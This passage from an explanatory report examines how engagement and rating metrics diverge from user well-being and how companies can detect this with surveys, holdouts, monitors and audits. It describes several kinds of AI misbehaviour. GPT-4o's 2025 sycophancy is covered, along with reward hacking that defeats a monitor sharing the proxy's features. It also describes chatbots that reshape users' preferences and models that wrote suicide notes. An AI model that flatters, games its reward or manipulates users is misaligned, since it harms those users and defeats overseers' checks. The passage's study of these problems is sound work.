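YouTube changed its ranking system more gradually. Its managers decided to suppress clickbait while they were still pursuing a billion hours of viewing a day, and around 2015 the company began to add measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility". Penalising clickbait reduced engagement at first. According to John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, which Stray cites, engagement recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos.

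Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop with researchers and platform staff, explains how platforms can use survey answers in ranking. YouTube asks some users how satisfied they are with its recommendations, and Facebook asks whether particular posts are "worth your time". Platforms get too few answers to rank everything by them, so engineers typically train a model to predict how a user would answer about each item and add the prediction to the item's ranking score.

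In 2020, Stray wrote that YouTube had not said exactly what its new metrics were. The company gave more detail in a 2021 blog post by Cristos Goodrow, its vice president of engineering. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

Ranking by valued watch time instead of watch time can change which video comes first. Suppose a viewer would probably watch one video for 20 minutes, with a 30% chance of rating it highly, and another for 10 minutes, with an 80% chance. The first has the higher watch time, but the second has the higher expected valued watch time (10 × 0.8 = 8 minutes, compared with 20 × 0.3 = 6). This is an improvement if the first video is clickbait, but valued watch time can also be high for someone who stays up until three in the morning watching excellent videos, because they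 may give them all five stars.

The data are also limited. The workshop report warns that frequent surveys make people less willing to answer, that some types of people respond more than others, and that voluntary surveys rarely follow the same person over time. It suggests paying a panel of users to give regular feedback. Platform staff at the workshop said that only 1% or 2% of users use the controls for adjusting their own feeds, so those controls are no substitute for this feedback.

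YouTube's goal and proxy are fairly well documented, but the weight it gives to satisfaction and the effect of that weight on users are not. The clickbait episode offers only limited evidence that people came to prefer the new recommendations. They returned to watching as much as before, but viewing time is the measure that the satisfaction surveys were meant to correct.

### Ranking by what people say they want

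Researchers outside the platforms have studied how a feed would change if it followed people's stated preferences instead of engagement. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked how each tweet made the person feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

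| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings towards their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

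Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement-based feed got people to spend more time on the platform. By that measure, the feed looked like a clear success, but people liked its tweets only slightly more overall and liked its political tweets less.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Compared with the engagement-based feed, these tweets were less angry, sad and anxious, and made people happier. They were also less partisan and hostile.

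However, the hostility fell mostly because people saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. Such a feed could be more pleasant to read while showing people less of what their opponents think. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell much further and people's exposure to their own side did not increase. This suggests that a platform could combine stated preferences with a second criterion, though someone would have to choose that criterion.

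The simulation doesn't show what would happen on a real platform. Nobody used the new feed, which drew from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected for engagement. People also rated their feelings and their preferences in the same survey, so it is unsurprising that the tweets they wanted made them happier. Their answers describe reactions to single tweets, and a person can enjoy every tweet in a feed and still regret the time spent reading them.

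### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI found that the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI believes the sycophancy arose partly because the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says they can favour agreeable answers.

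Several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 in users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 in users' ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

If two changes each shift 20 percentage points of weight from the primary signal to approval, either alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but both together put the flattering reply first. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes looked beneficial when tested alone. It has not disclosed the actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so the role of the thumbs data is still the company's inference.

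OpenAI had no sycophancy test before the launch, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. Some of its expert testers were concerned about the model's tone and style. The company launched the model anyway because the numbers were favourable, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night they changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. They could act this fast largely because users can recognise absurd flattery in a single reply and post it online. A chatbot that slowly makes people lonelier is harder to catch because nobody can see the effect in one conversation.

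### What OpenAI says it measures now

In its first statement after the episode, OpenAI promised to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality and to look for ways to include broader, democratic feedback. In its second, which the software developer Willison (2025) likened to a good report on a system outage, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It would also block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good, and let some users try new models early and comment on them.

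In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post from August 2025, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. However, the trials of relationship-seeking chatbots showed that return visits are a weak sign of benefit. In 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench.

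These measures would make another episode like April 2025 easier to catch, but they don't show what OpenAI now trains its models to maximise. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily but didn't define it or give a time span or a number, and a behaviour test used before launch doesn't necessarily affect the training reward.

### Where the faults lay

| | Facebook | YouTube | OpenAI |
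|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sound, but mixed with reviving engagement | Satisfaction with videos, which is narrower than well-being | Sound, but loosely defined |
| Proxy | Poor: counted comments whatever they said | Better than watch time, but based on few answers | Useful for spotting errors, biased towards agreement |
| Weight | Too high for comments and reshares | Unpublished | Probably too high relative to the primary signal |
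| Follow-up | Internal surveys of feed quality; no published result for well-being | No published result for well-being | Fast correction of visible behaviour; no published result for well-being |

Facebook's main mistake was its choice of proxy. Changing the weights could reduce the damage, and cutting the weight on "angry" reactions to zero probably did, but no weight on comments can separate kind ones from cruel ones. To do that, Facebook would have had to measure what people wrote or how they felt about it afterwards. The weight seems to have mattered more at OpenAI, because thumbs ratings can be useful in a reward that also includes signals to counterbalance them. YouTube has published too little to show whether its satisfaction metric has a similar fault.

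Publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's formula over months, so a test before launch could not have shown the full effect. GPT-4o, by contrast, became sycophantic through OpenAI's own training process, without any action by outsiders, so a suitable test could have caught the flaw before release.

None of the three companies published any measure of how its changes affected people's lives, though a company of Facebook's size could have afforded to collect one. Facebook surveyed 69,000 people to help choose its weights. It could have randomly assigned that many people to the old or new ranking and later asked them to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. If everyone had replied and answers had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference between the groups would have been about 0.015 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of about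 0.04 points.

Even this experiment would not have detected all of the harm. Once publishers began writing angrier posts to suit the new formula, people who still had the old ranking would have seen those posts too. Satisfaction could then have fallen by the same amount in both groups.

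## How can divergence from well-being be detected?

Facebook ran an experiment of this kind but didn't publish the result. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal document from 2018 about a survey of 100,000 people. The survey compared users who had the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a holdout group that Facebook had kept without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being.

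The comparison was informative because Facebook was optimising for comments and reshares, not for answers to that survey. A company that looks only at its target metric can't tell success from divergence, since the metric rises in both cases. It needs a second measure that tracks well-being better than the target does and that nobody is trying to raise. Every such measure is slow, noisy or incomplete, so a company has to combine several and know what each would miss.

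### How many people to ask

A survey can miss a real change simply because too few people answered. If *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the number of answers needed from each group is

answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the survey an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* (its power). The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 2 points for life satisfaction, which is scored from 0 to 10.

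| Difference, in standard deviations | Difference in life satisfaction | Answers per group | Invitations per group if 20% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 points | 1,570 | 7,850 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 points | 6,280 | 31,400 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 points | 39,000 | 196,000 |

The last row is often the relevant one. Cunningham and colleagues report a workshop where platform staff and academics agreed that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. If Facebook split its 100,000 respondents evenly, it had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. Its result is therefore good evidence against a large average effect on the people surveyed, but a smaller effect could still matter across a billion users.

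Inviting more people makes up for a low response rate only if those who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose everyone starts with a life satisfaction of 7, and a new version of a chatbot lowers it to 5 for one user in twenty. The true average falls by 0.1 points. If half of the unharmed users answer the survey but only a tenth of the harmed ones do, harmed users make up about 1% of respondents instead of 5%, and the measured average falls by only 0.02 points.

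The response rates offer a clue. In this example, 48% of the new version's users would answer, compared with 50% of the old version's. With 10,000 invitations per group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. A company that finds such a gap should pay a random sample of the non-respondents to answer before it trusts the averages. Anderson and colleagues want chatbot providers to offer opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, but they accept that the answers can be sparse and biased.

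### Repeated surveys of random users

The simplest monitor is a monthly survey. The company draws a new random sample of accounts, including dormant ones, asks the same questions in the same order, and plots the average score beside the metric it optimizes. If thumbs ratings climb for half a year while life satisfaction falls, the company has reason to investigate, though a recession could produce the same pattern.

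Narrower questions respond more readily to product changes. Meta's TRIPS survey asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Such surveys can find harm that automated classifiers miss, since whether a message is harassment may depend on who sent it. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works" because a company can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but will struggle to raise general well-being.

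The wording of a narrow survey determines what it can detect. In a 2020 experiment, changes to Instagram reduced the severity of the bullying users reported but not its frequency, so a survey that only counted cases would have missed the improvement. A narrow question can also make a change look more important than it is. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change.

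### Long-term holdout groups

A holdout group helps to separate the product's effect from everything else that happens during the year. The company would proceed as follows:

1. Before a change, choose a random group of users who will keep the old version, and a comparison group who will get the new one.
2. Keep them apart for a year or more.
3. Survey both groups at dates fixed in advance, including people who have stopped using the product.
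4. Compare the groups on the target and on well-being. Divergence means that the new version is ahead on the first and behind on the second.

In the best-known cases, short and long tests gave opposite results. Facebook removed most of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, including the terms that demoted clickbait and "ad farm" pages. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the holdout group's by three months. Sigerson and colleagues describe a third case, in which Facebook began to send only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but a year later it was higher than in the control group.

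Most participants at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that such reversals are rare and that the public literature exaggerates them because a reversal makes a better story. Microsoft once reported that it could not find any experiment where a significant effect had changed direction. But participants said that systematic public evidence is scarce. They expected reversals mainly in pricing experiments, in games that charge players too aggressively, and after changes to content quality. A team trying to make a feed better for people will often change content quality, so it should probably expect more reversals than most teams.

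All three cases compare engagement after weeks with engagement after months or years, and none measured well-being. Facebook's users may have used the site less because clickbait bored them. A chatbot that made people dependent could increase use in the first month and still be increasing it two years later, so a holdout that recorded only use would never show a problem.

Holdouts need to run for a long time, partly because effects build up slowly. Participants said that, on social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining gap keeps halving every month, a one-week test captures about 15% of the final effect and a three-month holdout about 88%. Effects on friendships or skills may take longer.

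Companies also can't easily tell from a holdout which change caused a difference, because they usually keep updating the product during the year and the result reflects all the updates together. The company must keep an old version running, and the people on it go without any improvements. Meta's *integrity holdouts* have a similar drawback, because the company exempts a small share of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to have a baseline for judging its safety work.

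In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) think the benefits of long-term holdouts justify the drawbacks. Their expert group wants platforms to continuously run holdouts that last at least 12 months, publish the combined results and have an independent third party audit them. Publishing the results would help detect divergence from well-being only if platforms also had to measure well-being.

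### Checking groups of users separately

Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, offers a way to look for groups in which a proxy gives the wrong signal. The method takes past experiments with known long-term outcomes and divides the users in each one into groups, for example by how active they are. It calls a group "fragile" in an experiment if the change moved the proxy in one direction within that group while the long-term outcome for all users moved in the other. The fragility rate is the share of all such group results that are fragile. PROXIMA then combines three quantities into a reliability score from 0 to 1:

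reliability = 0.6 × correlation + 0.2 × directional accuracy + 0.2 × (1 − fragility rate)

The correlation is between effects on the proxy and effects on the outcome, and it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Directional accuracy is the share of experiments in which the two effects had the same sign.

Amudala tested the method on 50 simulated experiments made from advertising data and 30 from short-video app data. The best proxy had a fragility rate of 13% in advertising and 68% in video. In video, the proxy still had the right overall direction in 97% of experiments, so a company that checked only the overall direction would have thought it almost perfect.

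PROXIMA compares a group's proxy with the outcome for everyone instead of with that group's own outcome, a weakness that matters for well-being. The table shows hypothetical effects of a friendlier chatbot, in standard deviations.

| Group | Share of users | Effect on ratings | Effect on well-being | Does PROXIMA flag it? | Does the proxy mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults living with others | 70% | +0.10 | +0.05 | No | No |
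| Adults living alone | 20% | +0.15 | −0.06 | No | Yes |
| Teenagers | 10% | −0.05 | −0.03 | Yes | No |
| Everyone | 100% | +0.10 | +0.02 | | |

PROXIMA flags the teenagers, whose ratings fell along with their well-being, but misses the people living alone, whose ratings rose while the chatbot made their lives worse. Amudala chose the comparison because a team usually makes one launch decision for everyone. To protect people living alone, the company would have to measure their well-being directly. Detecting an effect of 0.06 takes about 4,400 answers per version from that group, or about 22,000 per version if the company surveys all users at random.

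Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a change has no effect on a group, the sign of its measured effect is random, and PROXIMA does not correct for this. Significance tests help, but with 12 independent groups and a 5% threshold, there is still a 46% chance that at least one group will appear harmed when none is. The company can name a few groups in advance and use a stricter threshold for each.

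### Monitoring metrics and rolling correlation

A monitoring metric can fail even if nobody tries to raise it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correctness. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7% because most replies no longer contained a properly formatted answer. Many seem to have reached the length limit before giving one.

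The researchers had also built a warning score to flag text that merely looks lawyerly. But the score depended on the same features as the reward, above all length. As replies grew to the maximum length, nearly all of them scored near the top, so the score no longer separated good replies from bad ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a monitor must be structurally independent of the proxy. By this standard, a star rating at the end of a conversation is a poor monitor for thumbs ratings, since flattery can raise both.

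They also tracked how closely the reward followed correctness during training, using a rolling correlation that they call the Goodhart Divergence Metric:

rolling correlation = correlation between proxy scores and true scores over the most recent outputs

The correlation between the proxy and well-being should be close to 1 when the proxy is working and drift towards 0 or below as the two diverge. In one experiment, the average reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the correlation stayed near zero, ending at −0.02. The correlation therefore showed that the proxy was uninformative, but the experiment could not show when a working proxy begins to fail, because this proxy had never worked.

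The rolling correlation can also miss a collapse. Suppose three early replies have proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and true scores of 1, 2 and 3. Later in training, three replies have proxy scores of 11, 12 and 13 and true scores of −9, −8 and −7. The correlation is exactly 1 both times, although the average true score has fallen from 2 to −8. Sahoo and Shenk's second measure, the Regret Gap, would catch this because it compares changes in the averages:

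regret gap = rise in proxy − α × rise in true score

Here α converts true scores into the proxy's units, based on how the two moved together at the start of training. With α = 1, the gap is 10 − (−10) = 20. If the two were unrelated from the start, α would be close to zero and the gap would mostly reflect the rise in the proxy.

Legal questions have an answer key, so the researchers could calculate both measures continuously. A chatbot company would have to match each user's ratings with an answer that arrives weeks later, such as whether the user regrets taking the advice. Reliably detecting a fall in the correlation between the two from 0.20 to 0.10 would take about 1,500 matched pairs in each period. Such a fall can happen when a team starts optimizing the proxy directly. A participant at the workshop on long-term evaluation gave the example of a team that raises seven-day engagement by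 sending a notification every seven days, so early engagement no longer predicts lasting engagement.

### Multi-session tests of chatbots

Behaviour tests such as ImpactBench can show a problem before release, but most simulate one short conversation. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes SIM-VAIL, which tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations of at most ten turns each. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six reasons for talking to a chatbot. They scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk and found the most concerning behaviour with simulated users who had psychosis or mania.

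Anderson and colleagues argue that short tests miss harms that build up through repeated small nudges. Families of people who came to harm describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from others, and rarely describe a single catastrophic reply. To test for these gradual harms, a developer could write a simulated user whose life changes between sessions. In the first week, she asks whether a slow reply from her boyfriend means anything. By the third week, she asks every night and has stopped seeing a friend. The chatbot remembers earlier sessions, and a judge scores whether it notices the pattern, challenges her or keeps reassuring her.

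The developer should then run the same simulated months after every major update, as Anderson and colleagues recommend, and compare which users the system agrees with and which it pushes back on. This test covers only the user behavior that the simulation's designers thought to include.

### Interviews and complaints

Users report problems that researchers didn't think to include in a survey or test. A company can find these problems by interviewing a few dozen users about how its chatbot fits into their lives and by reading unsolicited complaints. The two methods suit different problems, and complaints are better for finding rare ones. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a thousand, 30 random interviews have only a 3% chance of including anyone affected. But if the chatbot has 100 million users, it would harm 100,000 of them, and if 1% of those complained, the company would receive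 1,000 complaints.

Complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones, and note that some people file reports to hurt a rival or promote a cause. People also can't complain about harm they haven't noticed. Complaints are therefore most useful as leads. If several people describe the same problem, the company can add a question about it to the survey to find out how many others have it.

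### Outside audits

A company that runs every check itself can still choose lenient tests or ignore the results. Transluce's mental health evaluation shows what outsiders can do about this. It covered models from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026, and worked as follows:

1. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including Crisis Text Line and the American Psychological Association, helped to define and validate the 14 behaviours.
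2. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. They did not hand over the conversations, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).
3. The simulated users, many of them difficult edge cases, talked to each model, and automated judges scored the conversations. Transluce checked the judges partly against human labels.
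4. Transluce published the transcripts, the judges' results and its scoring rules, along with a template of its legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed people to human support more often than older models did. The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models still helped write a farewell note to the family, or a story about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user.

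Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a model may urge someone to seek support and also write their suicide note. That is better than writing the note alone, but a company that monitored only how often its chatbot mentioned a hotline would see a good score and miss the harm.

The sample size also limits what "almost never" can show. More than 50,000 conversations across 77 model variants is an average of about 650 each. If a variant never failed in 650 independent conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 220, at 95% confidence. Repeated conversations with the same simulated users are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

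The audit also depended on the companies' cooperation. Transluce could not inspect the chats behind the patterns it received, and it could test older models such as GPT-4o only through the developer interface, because the consumer apps no longer offered them. A second audit can reveal what the first one missed. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Because both evaluations concern people in crisis, neither would show whether a chatbot was slowly making its ordinary users lonelier.

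### A monitoring plan

Suppose a company trains its chatbot partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and wants to give it a warmer personality. It randomly assigns 200,000 users to the new version and 200,000 to the old one for a year, and expects 20% of each group to answer its surveys. Before the launch, it writes down what it will measure and what result will make it act.

| What the company checks | Threshold | Response |
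|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction after six months | New version lower by at least 0.014 standard deviations | Stop the rollout |
| Survey response rates | Groups differ by more than 0.4 percentage points | Pay a sample of non-respondents to answer before using the averages |
| Loneliness in four groups named in advance | Significantly higher in any group, at a 1.25% level | Interview people in that group and repeat the survey |
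| Correlation between ratings and regret a month later, from 1,500 pairs per quarter | Falls by more than 0.07 from one quarter to the next | Stop training on new thumbs data |
| 2,000 simulated months before each release | Constant reassurance in 2 percentage points more of them than in the last release | Delay the release |
| Complaints | Three people independently report the same serious problem in a week | A clinician reviews the conversations |
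| Yearly outside audit | Serious harm that the other checks missed | Publish the finding and add a check for it |

The first threshold is the smallest difference that would be statistically significant with 40,000 answers per group. With 5,000 per group, the margin of error would be about ±0.04, so a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a fall almost three times as large as the threshold. The company should record such a result as inconclusive and survey more people.

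Some alarms will be false. If five of these checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 23% chance of at least one in any round. This is why most of the responses involve gathering more evidence or waiting, and the company makes a single comparison the main test for stopping the rollout.

Fixing the thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain away bad results. OpenAI, for example, overrode its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o because the numbers were favourable. The authority to stop the rollout should also belong to someone whose pay doesn't depend on thumbs ratings. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge their product teams, which would let outsiders check this.

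## When and how should a metric be revised?

A company that repeatedly finds in its checks that its metric diverges from well-being has to decide whether to change its product or the metric. If the metric is the problem, the right fix depends on why it failed.

A metric may need revision because people or systems have learned to game it. Stray warns in a Partnership on AI post that gaming may limit a metric's useful life. Havrda and Rakova think all metrics invite gaming, so they want developers and the people affected to review their indicators together regularly. If a company uses comments to measure friendly conversation and publishers learn to provoke angry ones, the goal may still be sound, but the company needs a better way to measure it.

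Circumstances and priorities also change. Stray's example is a hospital closure that suddenly makes emergency care a community's main concern. Success can change priorities too. Once a gig-work platform has steadied its drivers' incomes, the drivers may care more about something else. The old metric may still be accurate in such cases, but the company has to ask people again what matters to them.

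Other metrics were poor from the start, like Facebook's points for comments, which never distinguished kind comments from cruel ones. People may also discover what they want only by judging examples, which Zent and colleagues call "criteria drift". Someone might ask for a warm chatbot, read fifty warm replies and realise that she cares more about honesty. But people's answers also vary when nothing important has changed, so a company should compare any shift with the variation it finds when it asks the same people twice within two weeks.

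### Questioning the goal

In the 1970s, the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön described two ways for an organisation to learn. In single-loop learning, it notices that it is missing a target and adjusts what it does, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. In double-loop learning, it also asks whether the target is right, like someone who wonders whether the room needs to be so warm.

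Facebook did plenty of single-loop learning, adjusting its product to meet its targets. But Zuckerberg refused to launch changes that substantially reduced "meaningful social interactions", so evidence of harm had little chance of changing the target itself. Double-loop learning, which revises the target, needs an occasion when a fall in the current metric doesn't count as an objection.

### What regular revision can guarantee

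Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimising a fixed proxy eventually does harm, has a second part about proxies that people can revise. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under certain conditions, true value keeps rising if the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest "sensitivity":

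sensitivity = value of a little more of the attribute ÷ resources that it uses up

In their recommender example, where the limit applies to the squares of the attributes, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 ÷ (2 × its current level), so the scarcest attribute matters most. The table uses the same invented starting point as before and a proxy that can include only two of the four attributes.

| | Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | True value | What the proxy should contain |
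|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 each | 6.4 each | 18.8 | Revenue and quality (sensitivity 0.17, against 0.08) |
| Part-way | 5.0 each | 5.0 each | 20.0 | Nothing: all four are equal, so it is time to stop |
| Too late | 6.0 each | 3.7 each | 19.5 | Diversity and well-being (0.13, against 0.08) |

Suppose revenue and quality each rise by one unit a month. A company that reviews the proxy monthly will stop optimizing it after two months, at the best point. If the company reviews it yearly, diversity and well-being will have been at zero for about eight months by the first review.

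The guarantee depends on these conditions:

- The system is efficient, so it reduces an omitted attribute only to increase one in the proxy. Otherwise it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.
- The system changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews.
- Each further increase in an attribute adds no more value, and uses no fewer resources, than the last.
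- The reviewers can see every attribute, including those outside the proxy. They know which matter most at the moment and value them correctly.
- The system can't prevent the reviewers from changing the proxy or switching it off.

Even then, improvement can stop before the best outcome. If revenue, quality and diversity are all at 4.0 and well-being is at 7.2, true value is 19.2. The first three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, but the proxy holds only two, so the system might raise those two at the expense of the third. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision reaches the best outcome if the system also leaves every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. In that case, the proxy should pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one.

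The condition about reviewers is the hardest to meet for well-being. If a survey takes six months to detect a loss of friendships, reviewing monthly provides no more information than reviewing every six months. The model also has a single reviewer who makes no mistakes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limited rationality and disagreement between people to future work. Their result is a good reason to revise proxies regularly and to slow the system down when measurement is slow, but it doesn't show that real reviews will improve well-being.

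### A procedure for revision

A company could organise its reviews as follows:

1. Fix the triggers before launch. A failed check in the monitoring plan should start a review, and so should a date, perhaps every two years, because priorities can change without setting off an alarm.
2. Decide who may call a review. If only the team in charge of the metric can do so, its bonuses may depend on not asking. Outside auditors and the people who helped to choose the metric should have the same right.
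3. Reconvene the people affected, along with some who weren't involved last time. They should discuss whether the goal is still right before they see any replacement metrics.
4. Measure the old and new metrics side by side, on the same people, before anyone optimises the new one.
5. Publish the decision, the evidence for it and the options that the group rejected.

The fourth step comes before optimisation because nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two metrics is inherent, and how much comes from inflating the new one, if the team is already trying to raise it during the comparison.

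### How the UK revised its well-being statistics

The UK's Office for National Statistics has published measures of national well-being since 2011. It chose them after a public debate that drew more than 34,000 responses, and grouped 44 measures into ten areas such as health, relationships and the environment. It began a review in October 2022 because the framework was over ten years old.

The office surveyed the public about what mattered to their well-being. It also surveyed people who use the statistics, and received 120 responses with about 600 comments. It commissioned focus groups with LGBT+, Black and Arab adults because its earlier research had found these groups were more likely to report low well-being. An advisory group of experts met four times. The office then judged possible measures by whether they filled a gap, showed inequality, covered the whole country and were published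 often enough.

It added 22 measures and removed six, bringing the total to 60, and gave a reason for each decision. For example, it dropped the percentage of people with a disability because a rise or fall in that figure is weak evidence of how well disabled people are living. It promised to break down the other measures by disability instead.

The review did not change the ten areas, after initial research found that they still represented national well-being. This kept the framework recognisable, but it also focused most of the consultation on how to measure each area rather than whether the areas were right.

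Old and new metrics should overlap because they can show opposite trends. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used to report the share of people with very high life satisfaction, but switched to the share with low satisfaction to draw attention to those at risk. Suppose that in one year the share with very high satisfaction falls from 30% to 27% and the share with low satisfaction falls from 6% to 5%. Well-being would appear to decline on the old measure but improve on the new one. Analysts can still calculate the old figure because both measures use the same survey question, but they can't do this when the question itself changes. ONS assesses long-term change over five years, according to its *UK Measures of National Well-being framework user guide* (2026), so a question it first asked in 2023 won't normally allow such a comparison until 2028.

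The revised framework soon needed another revision. The 2023 review had limited the list to about 60 measures to make quarterly updates feasible. Less than three years later, Heys (2026) explained in *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being* that these updates had been very hard to interpret. If only 30 of the 60 measures had new data, nobody could predict whether the other 30 would show the same trend. The office now updates the full set once a year and publishes seven headline measures every quarter, including life satisfaction, trust in other people and GDP per head. By June 2026 it had paused the quarterly estimates for one of the seven, greenhouse gas emissions, to concentrate on the quality of its priority statistics.

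These difficulties don't mean the review failed. The office explained its changes publicly, and the user guide says the office logs later changes, with reasons, in the published data tables. But a company should expect even a careful revision to contain mistakes, and should plan the next review when it finishes the current one.

### Keeping two versions of an AI evaluation

The research group METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. As models improved, METR ran short of tasks hard enough to test them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, compared the old and new estimates and released the data for both.

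The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2019 was about 196 days with either version. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days with the old version and 131 with the new one. Someone who saw only the old figure in one report and the new figure in the next might have concluded that progress had suddenly sped up, when METR had changed the test. The old estimate's uncertainty range extended down to 129 days, so the two figures are compatible. METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still offers the original version.

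Correcting a metric can also change its trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake. Fixing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Suppose the horizon appears to grow eightfold in 393 days, which is three doublings of 131 days each. If a correction lowers the last value by 20% and leaves the first unchanged, the horizon grows only 6.4-fold and the doubling time rises to about 147 days.

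METR could recalculate everything because it had kept the results for individual tasks. Old scores are also easier to update for AI models than for people, because an evaluator can often run an old model on new tasks but can't go back and ask last year's users a new question about how they felt then.

### When the system has shaped the people consulted

When the people affected are reconvened, their current views may not be a fair guide to what is good for them, because a chatbot may have changed those views. For example, someone who has spent a year with an AI companion may no longer think that a metric should count time with friends.

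Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He would rate the first step −100 and each later one +100, so the total after three steps is +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him. Retraining the system on his latest preferences might not help, because by then he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

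Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences an AI should serve and find a serious flaw in each. The table shows five of the eight.

| Preferences that count | Reason to choose them | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | She is the one living through it | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
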